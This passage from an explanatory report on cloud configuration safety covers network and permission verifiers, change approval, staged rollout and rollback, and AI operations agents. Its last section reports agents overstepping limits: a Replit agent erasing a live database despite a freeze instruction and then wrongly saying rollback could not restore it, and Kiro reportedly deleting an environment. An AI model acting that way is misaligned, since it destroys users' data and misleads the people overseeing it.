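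If the team had made an exception in February, as it might for a scanner's warning, both May changes would have passed. A rule that examines one resource at a time cannot detect a problem that arises only from a combination of resources.

Rego rules can also examine several resources together. The team could forbid any server from having both a port open to the internet and a role that reads invoices. That rule would have stopped the May role, although the port and role were still safe together without the network link. But it would miss an outsider who enters through a second server that can log in to the first. The port, the role and the link may also belong to three separate Terraform records, in which case no single plan contains them all. To cover every route, the rule's author would have to reproduce in Rego how the cloud forwards traffic and combines permissions.

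### Following packets through a network

Network verifiers already contain a model of how devices forward traffic. Batfish, the best known, is an open-source tool that reads the configuration files of routers, firewalls and cloud networks before anyone deploys them. It translates each manufacturer's format into a common one and simulates the messages routers exchange about routes. Once the routes stop changing, it produces a forwarding table for every device (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023, *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*).

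Batfish then builds a graph in which each connection carries a label, the set of packets that can pass along it. If *P*(*u*) is the set of packets that can reach point *u*, and *L*(*u*, *v*) is the label on the connection from *u* to *v*, then the packets that can reach *v* are:

*P*(*v*) = ⋃ (*P*(*u*) ∩ *L*(*u*, *v*))

The union covers every point *u* with a connection to *v*. Batfish starts with the packets of interest at their source and repeats the calculation until no set grows. For the shop, it would start with every possible packet from the internet. The test network's firewall would reduce this set to packets for port 8443, which would reach the test server. An empty set at the test server would have proved that no packet from the internet could reach it, whereas a tool such as ping tries only one packet at a time.

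Batfish stores each set of packets as a compressed diagram of yes-or-no decisions about the bits in a packet's header, because listing the packets would be impossible. The header needs 261 variables, whatever the size of the network. Brown and colleagues tested 11 real networks with up to 2,735 devices. These needed at most six more variables and took minutes to analyse. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* reports that an early version of Batfish found many violations in two university networks, and that the operators confirmed most of them as configuration errors.

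### Results at Alibaba

The most detailed record of verification in daily use comes from Alibaba, whose network between data centres has more than 2,000 routers. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye et al., 2025) describes the company's verifier, Hoyan, which applies a planned change to a model of the network, simulates the result and compares it with what the operators intended. Hoyan handles on the order of a hundred requests a week. Misconfiguration once caused 56% of Alibaba's network incidents and now causes 5%. These figures are shares of incidents, not counts, and they come from the team that built Hoyan, but a fall that large is hard to explain without the verifier.

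Yuan and colleagues also list the causes of the risks that Hoyan found in planned changes in 2024:

| Cause | Share of risks |
|---|---|
| Incorrect commands | 37.5% |
| Flaws in the design of the change | 34.4% |
| Misconfiguration already present | 15.6% |
| Faults in the network's links or routers | 6.3% |
| Other | 6.2% |

The third row is the closest available measurement of accumulated change. In these cases the planned change was correct, but it would have activated an older mistake on a device nobody planned to touch. Alibaba withholds the totals, but the percentages would fit 32 risks, with five in this row, so its share is only rough.

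In one real case, operators prepared two routers, M1 and M2, for a new route. Each was supposed to have a rule that blocked the route and, below it, a rule that accepted it. On the day of the change, operators would delete the blocking rule. The accepting rule was missing on M1, but this had no effect while the blocking rule was in place. Hoyan found that after the deletion M1 would still reject the route and send its traffic on a detour through M2, overloading a link. An engineer who reviewed only the planned deletion would have missed the problem.

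### Asking a solver about permissions

Permissions need a different kind of model. An AWS access policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. A request succeeds if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. *Stratified abstraction of access control policies* points out that checking each statement separately therefore cannot show that the whole policy is correct.

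*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, Amazon's tool for checking whole policies. Zelkova turns two policies into logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check whether one policy allows anything that the other does not.

Suppose someone at the shop proposes this policy for the invoice bucket, intending to let all staff except contractors read invoices:

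- Allow anyone to read files in "invoices".
- Deny contractors permission to read files in "invoices".

Let *p* be the person or program making a request, *a* the action, *r* the file and *n* the network that the request comes from. The new policy becomes:

*N* = (*a* = read ∧ *r* ∈ invoices) ∧ ¬(*p* = contractor ∧ *a* = read ∧ *r* ∈ invoices)

The security team wants nobody to read the bucket from outside the production network. It writes this invariant as a second policy, a boundary that also allows every action other than reading, because the check does not concern those:

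*B* = (*a* = read ∧ *n* = production) ∨ (*a* ≠ read)

The new policy stays within the boundary if *N* ⇒ *B* for every possible request. The solver looks for an exception, a request that satisfies *N* ∧ ¬*B*, which simplifies to:

*a* = read ∧ *r* ∈ invoices ∧ *p* ≠ contractor ∧ *n* ≠ production

A stranger reading an invoice from a home connection satisfies this condition, so the policy fails. The author forgot that "anyone" includes people outside the company. If the author adds *n* = production to the first statement, an exception would have to come from a network that both is and is not production. No such request exists, so the corrected policy passes for all requests, including those nobody thought to test.

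In practice the formulas also contain text patterns and address ranges. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and returns "unknown" if none finishes in time. AWS's control against public buckets then treats the bucket as public, which protects the data but can lock out legitimate users.

One of these solvers, cvc5, now handles about a billion calls a day at Amazon, according to *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*. That figure includes calls for other purposes and doesn't measure how many mistakes the checks prevented. Other providers have received less research attention. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) found little dedicated research on Azure's permissions.

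#### Combining the answers

Both kinds of tool might have missed the exposure of the shop's invoices. The bucket's policy stayed within the boundary because it still accepted requests only from the production network, but the May link changed which machines could send requests from there. An outsider would send a command to the test server, which would then make its own request to the bucket, so no packet would travel from the internet to the bucket.

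The exposure consists of four facts together:

reach(internet, test server) ∧ obeys(test server, outsiders) ∧ reach(test server, bucket) ∧ may_read(test role, invoices)

A network verifier can establish the first and third facts, and a permission solver can establish the fourth. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) mentions a tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that analyses several types of AWS policy together, which would help there. The second fact is about the program on port 8443, so someone who knows the program has to supply it.

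### Stating the invariant

Network operators rarely have a precise list of what must always be true. Brown and colleagues give the example "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts", which could mean that every host in A must reach every host in B, that some host in A must reach some host in B, or either of two readings in between. Even "public" needs a definition. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, explain that Zelkova classes a policy as public if, among other conditions, it admits more than a set number of internet addresses, though a policy that admits fewer could still admit an attacker.

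An invariant can also be too strict. A verifier checks every possible packet, so it may report that host A cannot reach service B when A forges its own address. This is technically a violation but does not need fixing, and many such reports can make a real fault easy to miss.

Omissions from the stated intention are more dangerous because the check then passes. At Alibaba, an operator correctly specified what a change should do but left out "others do not change". The plan passed Hoyan's check, but the change altered other routes and staff had to reverse it. In another case, an operator moving a few blocks of addresses to a different internet provider typed `ip-prefix` instead of `ipv6-prefix`, which would have moved every block of that type. The plan satisfied the stated intention, and only a separate check on traffic levels revealed the problem. Hoyan now adds "others do not change" by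 default.

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer lists who outside a customer's account can reach each resource, and the customer decides whether each entry is intended. Judging concrete entries is easier than coming up with an invariant, but the customer still has to recognise any entry that should not be there.

Language models can translate a written policy into a rule. *ARPaCCino* (2025) presents an agent that writes Rego rules from plain descriptions, checks Terraform files against them and corrects the files. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) adds automatic tests that include both requests the rule should allow and requests it should deny. The system derives these tests from its own interpretation of the policy, so if it took "contractors" to mean "external contractors", the rule and the tests would probably contain the same mistake. Both systems start from a written policy and can't supply an invariant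 that nobody has written down.

### When the model differs from the network

A proof about a model applies to the real network only if the two behave alike. Brown and colleagues found that most discrepancies came from undocumented behaviour. For example, a router's configuration may refer to a filter that nobody defined, and manufacturers do not document whether the router then accepts or rejects the routes. Of the inaccuracies that Alibaba found in Hoyan over about six months, 54% came from problems in its input monitoring data, such as missing routes or an outdated map of the network, rather than from its simulation.

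Many organisations cannot use these tools. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 30 network engineers, of whom 30% had tried verification. Among those who knew the tools, 74% named unsupported features as a main obstacle. The researchers, most of them at Google, also ran Batfish on 1,500 of the company's production router configurations in 2025, and it failed to parse every one.

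One proposal is to run the manufacturers' own router software in an emulated network and check the forwarding tables it produces. This removes the need for a hand-written model of routing, but each run covers only one set of circumstances. In a network with 1,000 links, two links can fail in 499,500 different combinations. Each would need its own run, whereas an analysis using a symbolic model can cover them all together.

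Two projects in 2026 kept the model but had language models write it. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) had coding agents add three missing routing features to a small verifier. After each attempt, the system compared the verifier's answers with a reference and returned any disagreements to the agent, while a second agent wrote harder tests. In all six runs, the final verifier matched the reference on every test. Each run had between 544 and 648 tests and cost $19 to $42. Protogeros and colleagues stress that matching the reference is weaker than a proof, although hand-written models have no proofs either. Batfish was the reference for two of the features, so the new models may have copied its errors.

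*Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (Hè, 2026) used a language model to write logical rules about forwarding and a solver to draw conclusions from them. A second agent tried to refute each rule with evidence from the network. The resulting network model matched 97.4% of the behaviour held back for testing, compared with 41% without the refutation step. It could compute what a change would affect in milliseconds. The test network was an emulation, and the model did not cover firewalls that track connections.

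AWS reduced the gap by proving the real program itself correct. According to AWS (2024), its engineers rewrote the engine that authorises a billion requests a second, proved that the new version meets its specification, and compared its decisions with quadrillions of past ones. Few organisations could do this for equipment they buy.

### Load, timing and stale checks

Most verifiers compute where traffic can go but not how much there will be, though Hoyan also simulates traffic levels from recorded flows. Arithmetic on settings can also catch some load problems. A rule that compared the web servers' total connections with the database's limit could have rejected the shop's fifth server in October. The size of Cloudflare's feature file depended on what a query returned, so no such rule could have predicted it.

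Checking the final state also leaves out the intermediate steps. A deployment that opens a port before it restricts a role may expose data for several minutes and still end in a safe state. The DynamoDB outage resulted from the order in which programs applied and deleted plans, so checking each plan's contents would not have prevented it.

The result of a check can also become out of date before the change takes effect. Suppose the shop checks the May role and the May network link at the same time, each against that morning's configuration. Neither change completes the path on its own, so both requests pass, and the invoices are exposed once both changes are live. The team could prevent this by checking changes one at a time, or by repeating the check just before each apply and allowing no other change in between. That gets harder as changes become more frequent, and Krentsel and colleagues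 report thousands of configuration changes a day in Google's network. An edit made in the console would bypass these checks.

Hè calls a stale model worse than none, because it can show a property as holding when the live network has already lost it. Alibaba therefore also checks the live network. After a change, Hoyan can simulate the updated network and compare the result with the real one within minutes, while operators can still reverse the change. It also tests the live configuration daily against dozens of invariants, regardless of how each setting got there, and these audits have found tens of high-risk problems.

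## Approving, staging and undoing changes

A verifier can check only the invariants that someone has written down. Organisations try to limit the remaining risk through change management, their procedures for proposing, approving, scheduling, recording and reversing changes. Many base these procedures on ITIL, widely used guidance on running IT services.

### From request to review

ITIL sorts changes into normal, standard and emergency changes. In the process Continuous Delivery (2010) describes for a normal change, someone files a request, reviewers assess it and, if they authorise it, the team plans and carries out the work. According to ServiceNow's *Change types*, a normal change needs several approvals, including one from a change advisory board, typically a group of managers and specialists from different teams. Staff usually schedule the work outside blackout windows, when the organisation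 allows no routine changes.

After a change, ITU Online's *Change Management ITIL* recommends that the team review whether it achieved its aim, whether the plan was accurate and whether monitoring was good enough. It also suggests asking, before approving any request, what the team would do if step three failed. If nobody can say, the change isn't ready.

### Changes approved once and repeated

A standard change is one that an organisation approves once and repeats without a fresh review. ServiceNow describes it as common and low-risk, with repeatable steps and a history of success. Atlassian's *Types of change management for ITSM teams* explains that no new review is necessary because the process has already passed a risk assessment. Staff still record each change. Without this class, a review board would have to discuss every replaced disk and would have less time for difficult changes.

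However, the risk of a change depends on the system as well as on the steps. Let *S₀* be the configuration on the day of the approval, *c* the change and *I* the invariant. At best, the board has checked that *I*(*c*(*S₀*)) is true. Repeating the change safely without review requires much more:

*I*(*S*) ⇒ *I*(*c*(*S*)) for every configuration *S* that the system may later have

Continuous Delivery quotes one of ITIL's examples, a "low-impact, routine application change to handle seasonal variation". The shop's October edit, which let the autoscaler run a fifth web server for Christmas, fits that description. The edit would have been safe before April, when another engineer raised the number of database connections per server.

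Access can accumulate in the same way. "Add a supplier's address to the firewall rule" may be a sound standard change until someone lets the server behind the firewall read invoices. The change's record of success is then misleading, because it dates from before the server had that access. Repeatable steps are also easy to automate, so a program could make hundreds of these changes and record each one correctly without anyone reviewing the total. An organisation could reduce this risk by giving each standing approval an expiry date, or by limiting how often staff may use it before someone reviews the combined effect.

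### Whether approval boards prevent failures

The best-known evidence against approval boards comes from DORA, a research programme now at Google Cloud. Its *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) surveyed people who build and run software and sorted them into four performance groups by how often they deployed, how long a change took to reach production, how quickly they restored service, and what share of changes failed. Respondents who needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. The report found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, but did find that it was associated with larger, less frequent releases, which the report linked to more failures.

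The figure of 2.6 is partly a result of the method, because two of the four measures concern speed and waiting for a board slows a change down. The lack of a link between board approval and failures matters more, but the survey measured failures coarsely. The best of its six answers covered any rate from 0% to 15%, so a board that cut failures from 10% to 2% would not have changed the answer.

DORA also surveyed everyone at a single point in time, so the results cannot show whether boards cause poor performance or follow it. Organisations often add approvals after a run of failures, as the report says. The researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, which probably favoured people already interested in fast, automated releases. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by members of the same team, found no correlation between outside approval and failure rates,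 according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, but it relied on surveys from 2014 to 2017 that have similar weaknesses.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, analysed more than a million changes that firms made in 2019, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency ones. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that some firms' boards did not reject any. The FCA suggested that boards might do more to coordinate changes than to check that they are safe.

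A board that approves nearly every change may still be useful. If 3.8% of major changes cause incidents, a board that foresaw every incident would still approve about 96% of major changes. Engineers may also prepare more carefully when they expect questions. The FCA found fewer change-related incidents at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year, so formal oversight may have benefits that DORA's categories were too broad to show. Other features of well-established firms could also explain the difference.

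#### Separation of duties

Supporters of formal approval can reply that it has purposes besides preventing outages. Some regulations require separation of duties, where someone other than the author must approve a change, so that nobody can commit fraud or plant a weakness alone. A survey of failed deployments does not measure that protection.

DORA accepts the aim but thinks a board is unnecessary. Its *Streamlining change approval* recommends having a colleague review each change during development, recording who wrote and approved it, and running automated tests. DORA argues that people far from the work may not understand a change's implications, and that boards should concentrate on coordinating teams.

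Peer review can satisfy the rule if the two people are independent. But if an agent opens a pull request under its own account and the developer who instructed it approves the request, one person has controlled the whole process, even though the log shows both an author and an approver.

Separation of duties would not have protected the shop's test server either, because someone other than the author approved each of the three changes. A central board might have seen all three requests, but it would have had to remember a port it had approved in February to spot the danger in May.

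### How closely reviewers look as volume rises

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. After ten months the company had nearly reached that target, and it labelled about 90% of requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer handled about twice as many requests as before, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Automated reviewers soon covered more requests than people did.

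Yet the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. This is evidence that quicker reviews don't let through many more bugs, at least at a company with good tools and automated checks. But people reverse or fix a change only after they notice a fault, so neither rate would reveal a change that works but grants too much access.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in each person's first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of humans' pull requests in the same projects declined over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone. However, the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The study had no measure of code quality,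 so it could not test this explanation.

Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described colleagues who approve requests as a formality. They also said it was hard to decide how closely to read a change without knowing how its author had used AI.

#### Permission prompts

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, so review becomes a series of very small decisions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are probably safe, so these rates alone do not show that users are careless.

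In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with a live system. But the decline within sessions is consistent with how users behave elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would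 do. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

Users can also tell an agent to always allow a type of command, much as an organisation approves a standard change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that this reduces fatigue but silently widens what the user trusts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written such a rule by hand. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything.

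Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those refusals will concern taste rather than safety, but a plan shows the purpose of the work and several steps together. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. An operations team that follows this advice would probably do better with a few substantial reviews a day than with hundreds of prompts.

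### Releasing a change in stages

Staged rollout limits the damage from a bad change that reviewers have missed. It usually works like this:

1. The team chooses health signals, such as the error rate, and decides how far they may worsen.
2. The deployment system applies the change to a small group, perhaps the company's own staff or one test region.
3. The system waits, then compares the signals with those from before the change.
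4. If the signals are healthy, the system moves on to a larger group. If not, it stops and restores the previous version.

The waiting time matters because some faults appear rarely. Suppose a change makes each server crash at random at a rate of *λ* times an hour. If the team watches *m* servers for *t* hours, the chance of seeing at least one crash is:

1 − e^(−*λmt*)

If a change makes each server crash on average once every 1,000 hours, testing it on 20 servers has a 2% chance of revealing the fault within an hour and a 38% chance within a day. Using 1,000 servers raises the chance within an hour to 63%, but the change then affects many more customers.

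#### Gandalf at Microsoft

Large providers also have to work out which change caused a fault. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe Microsoft's system for Azure, where engineers start more than 300 rollouts a day. Gandalf first looks for unusual numbers of each type of fault. It then scores every recent update as a possible cause:

score = Σ *wᵢ* log((*Pᵢ* − *B* + 1) ÷ (*B* + 1))

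*Pᵢ* is the number of faults that followed the update within time window *i*, and *B* is the number that occurred in the 72 hours before it. A fault that was just as common before the update therefore adds nothing to the score. The weights *wᵢ* are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the largest applies to faults within an hour of the update. Gandalf also checks whether the affected machines are mostly those that received the update. A classifier then decides whether the harm is serious enough to stop the rollout.

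A fast version of the analysis uses data from the hour before and after each deployment and takes about five minutes. A slower version covers 30 days. During 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' servers, and no bad rollout of these updates caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before they reached production.

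Gandalf raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 deployments of the services that manage those machines. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real faults. Li and colleagues report a recall (the share of real faults caught) of 99.8%, but by these counts Gandalf caught 37 of 39 real faults, or about 95%. The higher figure matches the share of approved deployments that were sound.

People can still overrule a system like Gandalf. In one case, it stopped a rollout, but the team insisted that the faults had nothing to do with its update, and the release manager let the rollout continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage, and the team then found the bug in its own code.

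#### Cloudflare's reforms

Before its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare staged new software but not new configuration. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that software went first to employees, then to growing shares of customers, while a configuration change could reach 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare chose this speed so that it could respond quickly to attacks.

Cloudflare had finished its reforms by spring 2026, according to its closing post on *Code Orange*. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors health signals and automatically reverses the change if they worsen. If a server receives a file it cannot read, as happened in November, it now keeps using the last good one. For one major service, free customers receive changes first. These measures directly address the faults behind both outages, although the post does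 not give outage rates from before and after the reforms.

Cloudflare also gave more staff emergency access to 18 important internal services because its own security systems had slowed the repairs. This should shorten outages, but it lets more people bypass the normal controls.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* argues that staging slows every deployment and makes little sense for many smaller companies.

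### Why excess access passes every stage

A permission that is too broad does not cause errors. If the shop had released its September firewall edit in stages, the error rate might even have fallen, because the contractor's staff could connect again. In the formula for crashes, *λ* is zero, so adding servers or waiting longer would not reveal the problem.

Some harms also take longer to appear than the monitoring period lasts. Datadog's first rules for automatically detecting faulty deployments examined the first 60 minutes after each one. Even Gandalf's 30-day period is short compared with the four years or more that Twilio's bucket was publicly writable.

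Gandalf gives less weight to old updates, since a new fault usually has a recent cause. Without this discount, its precision fell by 58.8%. However, the discount may lead it to attribute a fault to the wrong change when an old one left a hidden weakness. Li and colleagues describe an update that accidentally deleted an important folder but caused no immediate fault. When a customer's operating-system update later tried to use the folder, Gandalf attributed the fault to that later update.

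Staging limits the damage from a crash better than the damage from a leak. A faulty update that stops 1% of servers leaves 99% of customers unaffected, but if 1% of servers expose a password that works everywhere, an attacker may need only one of them. Many permissions cannot be staged, because a role or a bucket policy exists only once and any change to it takes effect for everyone immediately. To catch excess access during a rollout, a team would need a different check, such as comparing who can reach each resource before and after the change.

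### What rollback can restore

Rollback returns a setting to an earlier value, but it cannot reverse everything that happened in the meantime. The shop would get quite different results from reversing different changes:

| Change | What rollback restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The autoscaler's limit rises from four servers to five | The old limit | Nothing, apart from the extra cost or any outage |
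| A port opens to the internet | The old firewall rule | Copies of anything outsiders read, and any program they installed |
| A script deletes the invoice bucket | An empty bucket with the old settings | The loss of the invoices, unless there is a backup |
| Someone puts a password in a file | A file without the password | The password in older versions and other people's copies |

After a deletion, the team needs a recent backup to restore the data, and will still lose anything customers added after that backup was made. Anthropic's scale for rating harm by coding agents reflects the same distinction. A reversible change to a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help users focus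 on the irreversible ones.

Later changes can make even a simple setting hard to restore. The March edit let the shop's web server read invoices, and by September customers rely on that access to download their invoices, so reversing the edit would break downloads. Returning the whole system to its February configuration would close the exposure but discard seven months of other work. Reversing only the September firewall edit would also close the exposure, and would inconvenience only the contractor. When several changes together cause a problem, the best one to undo is often the one that the least depends on, regardless of which came last.

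### Small changes, large batches and freezes

If a team releases 50 changes together and something fails, any of the 50 could be the cause, as could an interaction within any of the 1,225 possible pairs. When the team releases changes one at a time and watches each, the latest change is the obvious place to start looking. Octopus Deploy's *Continuous Delivery Office Hours E6* adds that large batches are harder to test and that developers have begun to forget the oldest changes by release.

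Survey and company data both associate frequent releases with fewer failures. According to *State Of Dev Ops Report*, the elite group in DORA's 2019 survey deployed many times a day and had failure rates below 15%, compared with 46–60% for the low performers. The FCA also found higher success rates at firms that deployed more often. Neither result proves that frequent releases improve reliability, because a team with a sound system and good tests can safely release more often.

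Small releases help less with accumulated change. After 50 separate releases, the system contains the same 1,225 pairs of changes as after one large one, and an interaction that causes no immediate fault will go unnoticed either way. If the port, the role and the network link had arrived in a single quarterly release, though, one reviewer might have seen them side by side. A team can get both benefits by releasing changes individually and, every month or quarter, comparing the whole present configuration with the one from the last review.

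Freezes pause planned changes, often when an outage would be most expensive. For the shop, a December freeze would prevent some failures during its busiest weeks. But at 200 changes a week, a three-week freeze would leave 600 waiting, and releasing them together in January would create the large batch the team wanted to avoid. A freeze also doesn't stop autoscalers, provider updates or emergency fixes. The shop's fifth server would still have started on that busy December evening, because the edit that allowed it went live in October.

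## Language-model agents with operations access: deployments and mishaps

AWS and Microsoft sell operations agents that can change a customer's live infrastructure, and both offer an approval step before the agent carries out a proposed change. Most of the best-known mishaps instead involved coding agents that held or found credentials for live systems.

### What the providers' agents can do

#### AWS

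AWS sold its operations agent as AWS DevOps Agent for most of 2026, but its newest documentation calls it AWS Ops Agent. The agent looks for the cause of an incident by comparing performance data, code and recent deployments. AWS advises customers to grant it only read permissions for these investigations. The agent can also draft a mitigation plan, but until August 2026 a person or another tool had to carry it out.

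AWS's *Document history* records three updates since then. On 25 August AWS documented "directed actions", changes the agent makes at an operator's request. In November it expanded these for outside services such as GitHub and PagerDuty. On 2 December it added instructions for running a mitigation plan one stage at a time, stopping the plan, and rolling back its changes.

Takayama (2026) tested the August version in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The agent cannot change anything by default. An administrator must first register a role for it to use and then turn on agent actions. For each change, the agent proposes an operation, a target and, according to AWS, the steps for undoing it. If an operator approves, AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for that operation on that target.

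Let *R* be the operations that the registered role permits, *A* the operations that AWS supports for the agent, *P* the operation that the operator approved, and *G* the operations that the agent always refuses. The agent can then carry out only:

(*R* ∩ *A* ∩ *P*) \ *G*

The backslash means "except those in". The refused operations include deleting resources and changing the boundaries that cap a role's permissions. The agent also refuses to hand a role to another service, for example by starting a server with a role attached, because it could then use that server to act with permissions it lacks. An operator's approval does not override these refusals.

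AWS's ready-made policy for the registered role permits the agent to perform every operation on every resource, except most operations in a few services that manage identities, accounts and credentials. Unless the customer writes a narrower policy, any further limits come from AWS's list, the agent's refusals and the operator's judgement.

Takayama tested the agent on two faults from an AWS demonstration. In the first, he deleted the firewall rule that let traffic reach a database. The agent's plan would have restored the rule, but the agent could not carry it out because AWS did not yet support that operation. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for permission to add it, Takayama approved, and the application recovered.

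If that network had been described in Terraform, the new route would have been an out-of-band change, and a later `terraform apply` might have removed it. AWS has published another arrangement that avoids this problem. The agent passes its plan to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which edits the code and opens a pull request. The only step that needs a person is approving the request, which triggers the deployment.

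Both arrangements would probably have prevented the worst accidents described below, if the people approving the changes had paid attention. These arrangements are less effective against accumulated change, because people still approve each change separately.

#### Microsoft

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running) has two settings that customers choose separately. The permission level determines what the agent can reach, and the run mode determines whether it must ask before acting. According to Microsoft, the agent can act only if both settings allow it.

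| Permission level | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Investigates, and asks an administrator to lend it authority for a change | Investigates, and still has to ask for that authority |
| Privileged | Proposes changes for an administrator to approve | Makes changes without asking, within its permissions |

According to Microsoft, a Reader-level agent that needs to restart a service can use an administrator's permissions for that one operation and then return to its own. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* specifies that only administrators can approve actions in Review mode. Agents that should only monitor can run in a read-only mode.

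Azure's agent can take a wider range of actions than AWS's. It can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, and Microsoft's examples include restarting an application, resizing a server and creating a role assignment, which grants access to resources. In Autonomous mode, an agent with enough permissions could widen access without anyone approving that change. AWS's ready-made policy excludes the equivalent operations.

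Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode and switch to Autonomous when they are "confident in the pattern". This resembles approving a standard change, and in both cases a change elsewhere in the system can make a familiar pattern unsafe.

The agent can also investigate systems on AWS and Google Cloud. Connections to Google Cloud start with read access, and choosing write access in the agent's settings adds no permissions on Google's side, according to Microsoft.

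#### How much independence customers allow

Most businesses still have a person review an agent's critical decisions, according to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026). Many users complain that this defeats the purpose of automation because the agents are constantly waiting for people.

On 1 December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which is meant to remove some of that waiting. Customers define rules for their agents, and the service uses automated reasoning to prove that the agents will follow them. As with Amazon's Zelkova, a proof covers only stated rules. A rule against gradually opening a path to customers' data is much harder to state than a simple one such as "Never delete a production database".

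### Four deletions

#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and hosting programs. The agent had direct access to the application's live database. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent in conversation to make no more changes without his permission, but nothing in the system enforced these instructions.

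Lemkin said the agent ran a database command that erased live records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced that it would automatically separate development and production databases and offer a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separation addresses the cause more directly than a firmer instruction would, because it keeps the agent from reaching the production database.

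The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked after seeing empty results, and many reports repeated this. The explanation deserves little weight, because a language model generates explanations of its past behaviour in the same way as any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

#### Kiro at AWS, December 2025

The Financial Times and Amazon give different accounts of an AWS outage in mid-December 2025. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's AI tool Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. They said Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was unavailable for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI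 tools. A senior AWS employee described the outages as small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) places the region in mainland China. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It calls the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

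Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, and its statement does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but it disputes the cause and scale of the incident. It says the employee using Kiro had broader permissions than expected. Both the excessive permissions and the agent's choice to delete the environment could have contributed.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. Whether an engineer would have chosen to depends on what the engineers had asked Kiro to do, which neither account specifies. Amazon also says that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting. Broad permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why this request failed to prevent it. Someone may have approved the action without realising its effect, or may have turned the requests off.

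Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Review may catch an overly broad role before anyone uses it, but it would not necessarily stop an agent from taking a destructive action with an approved role.

#### DataTalks.Club, early 2026

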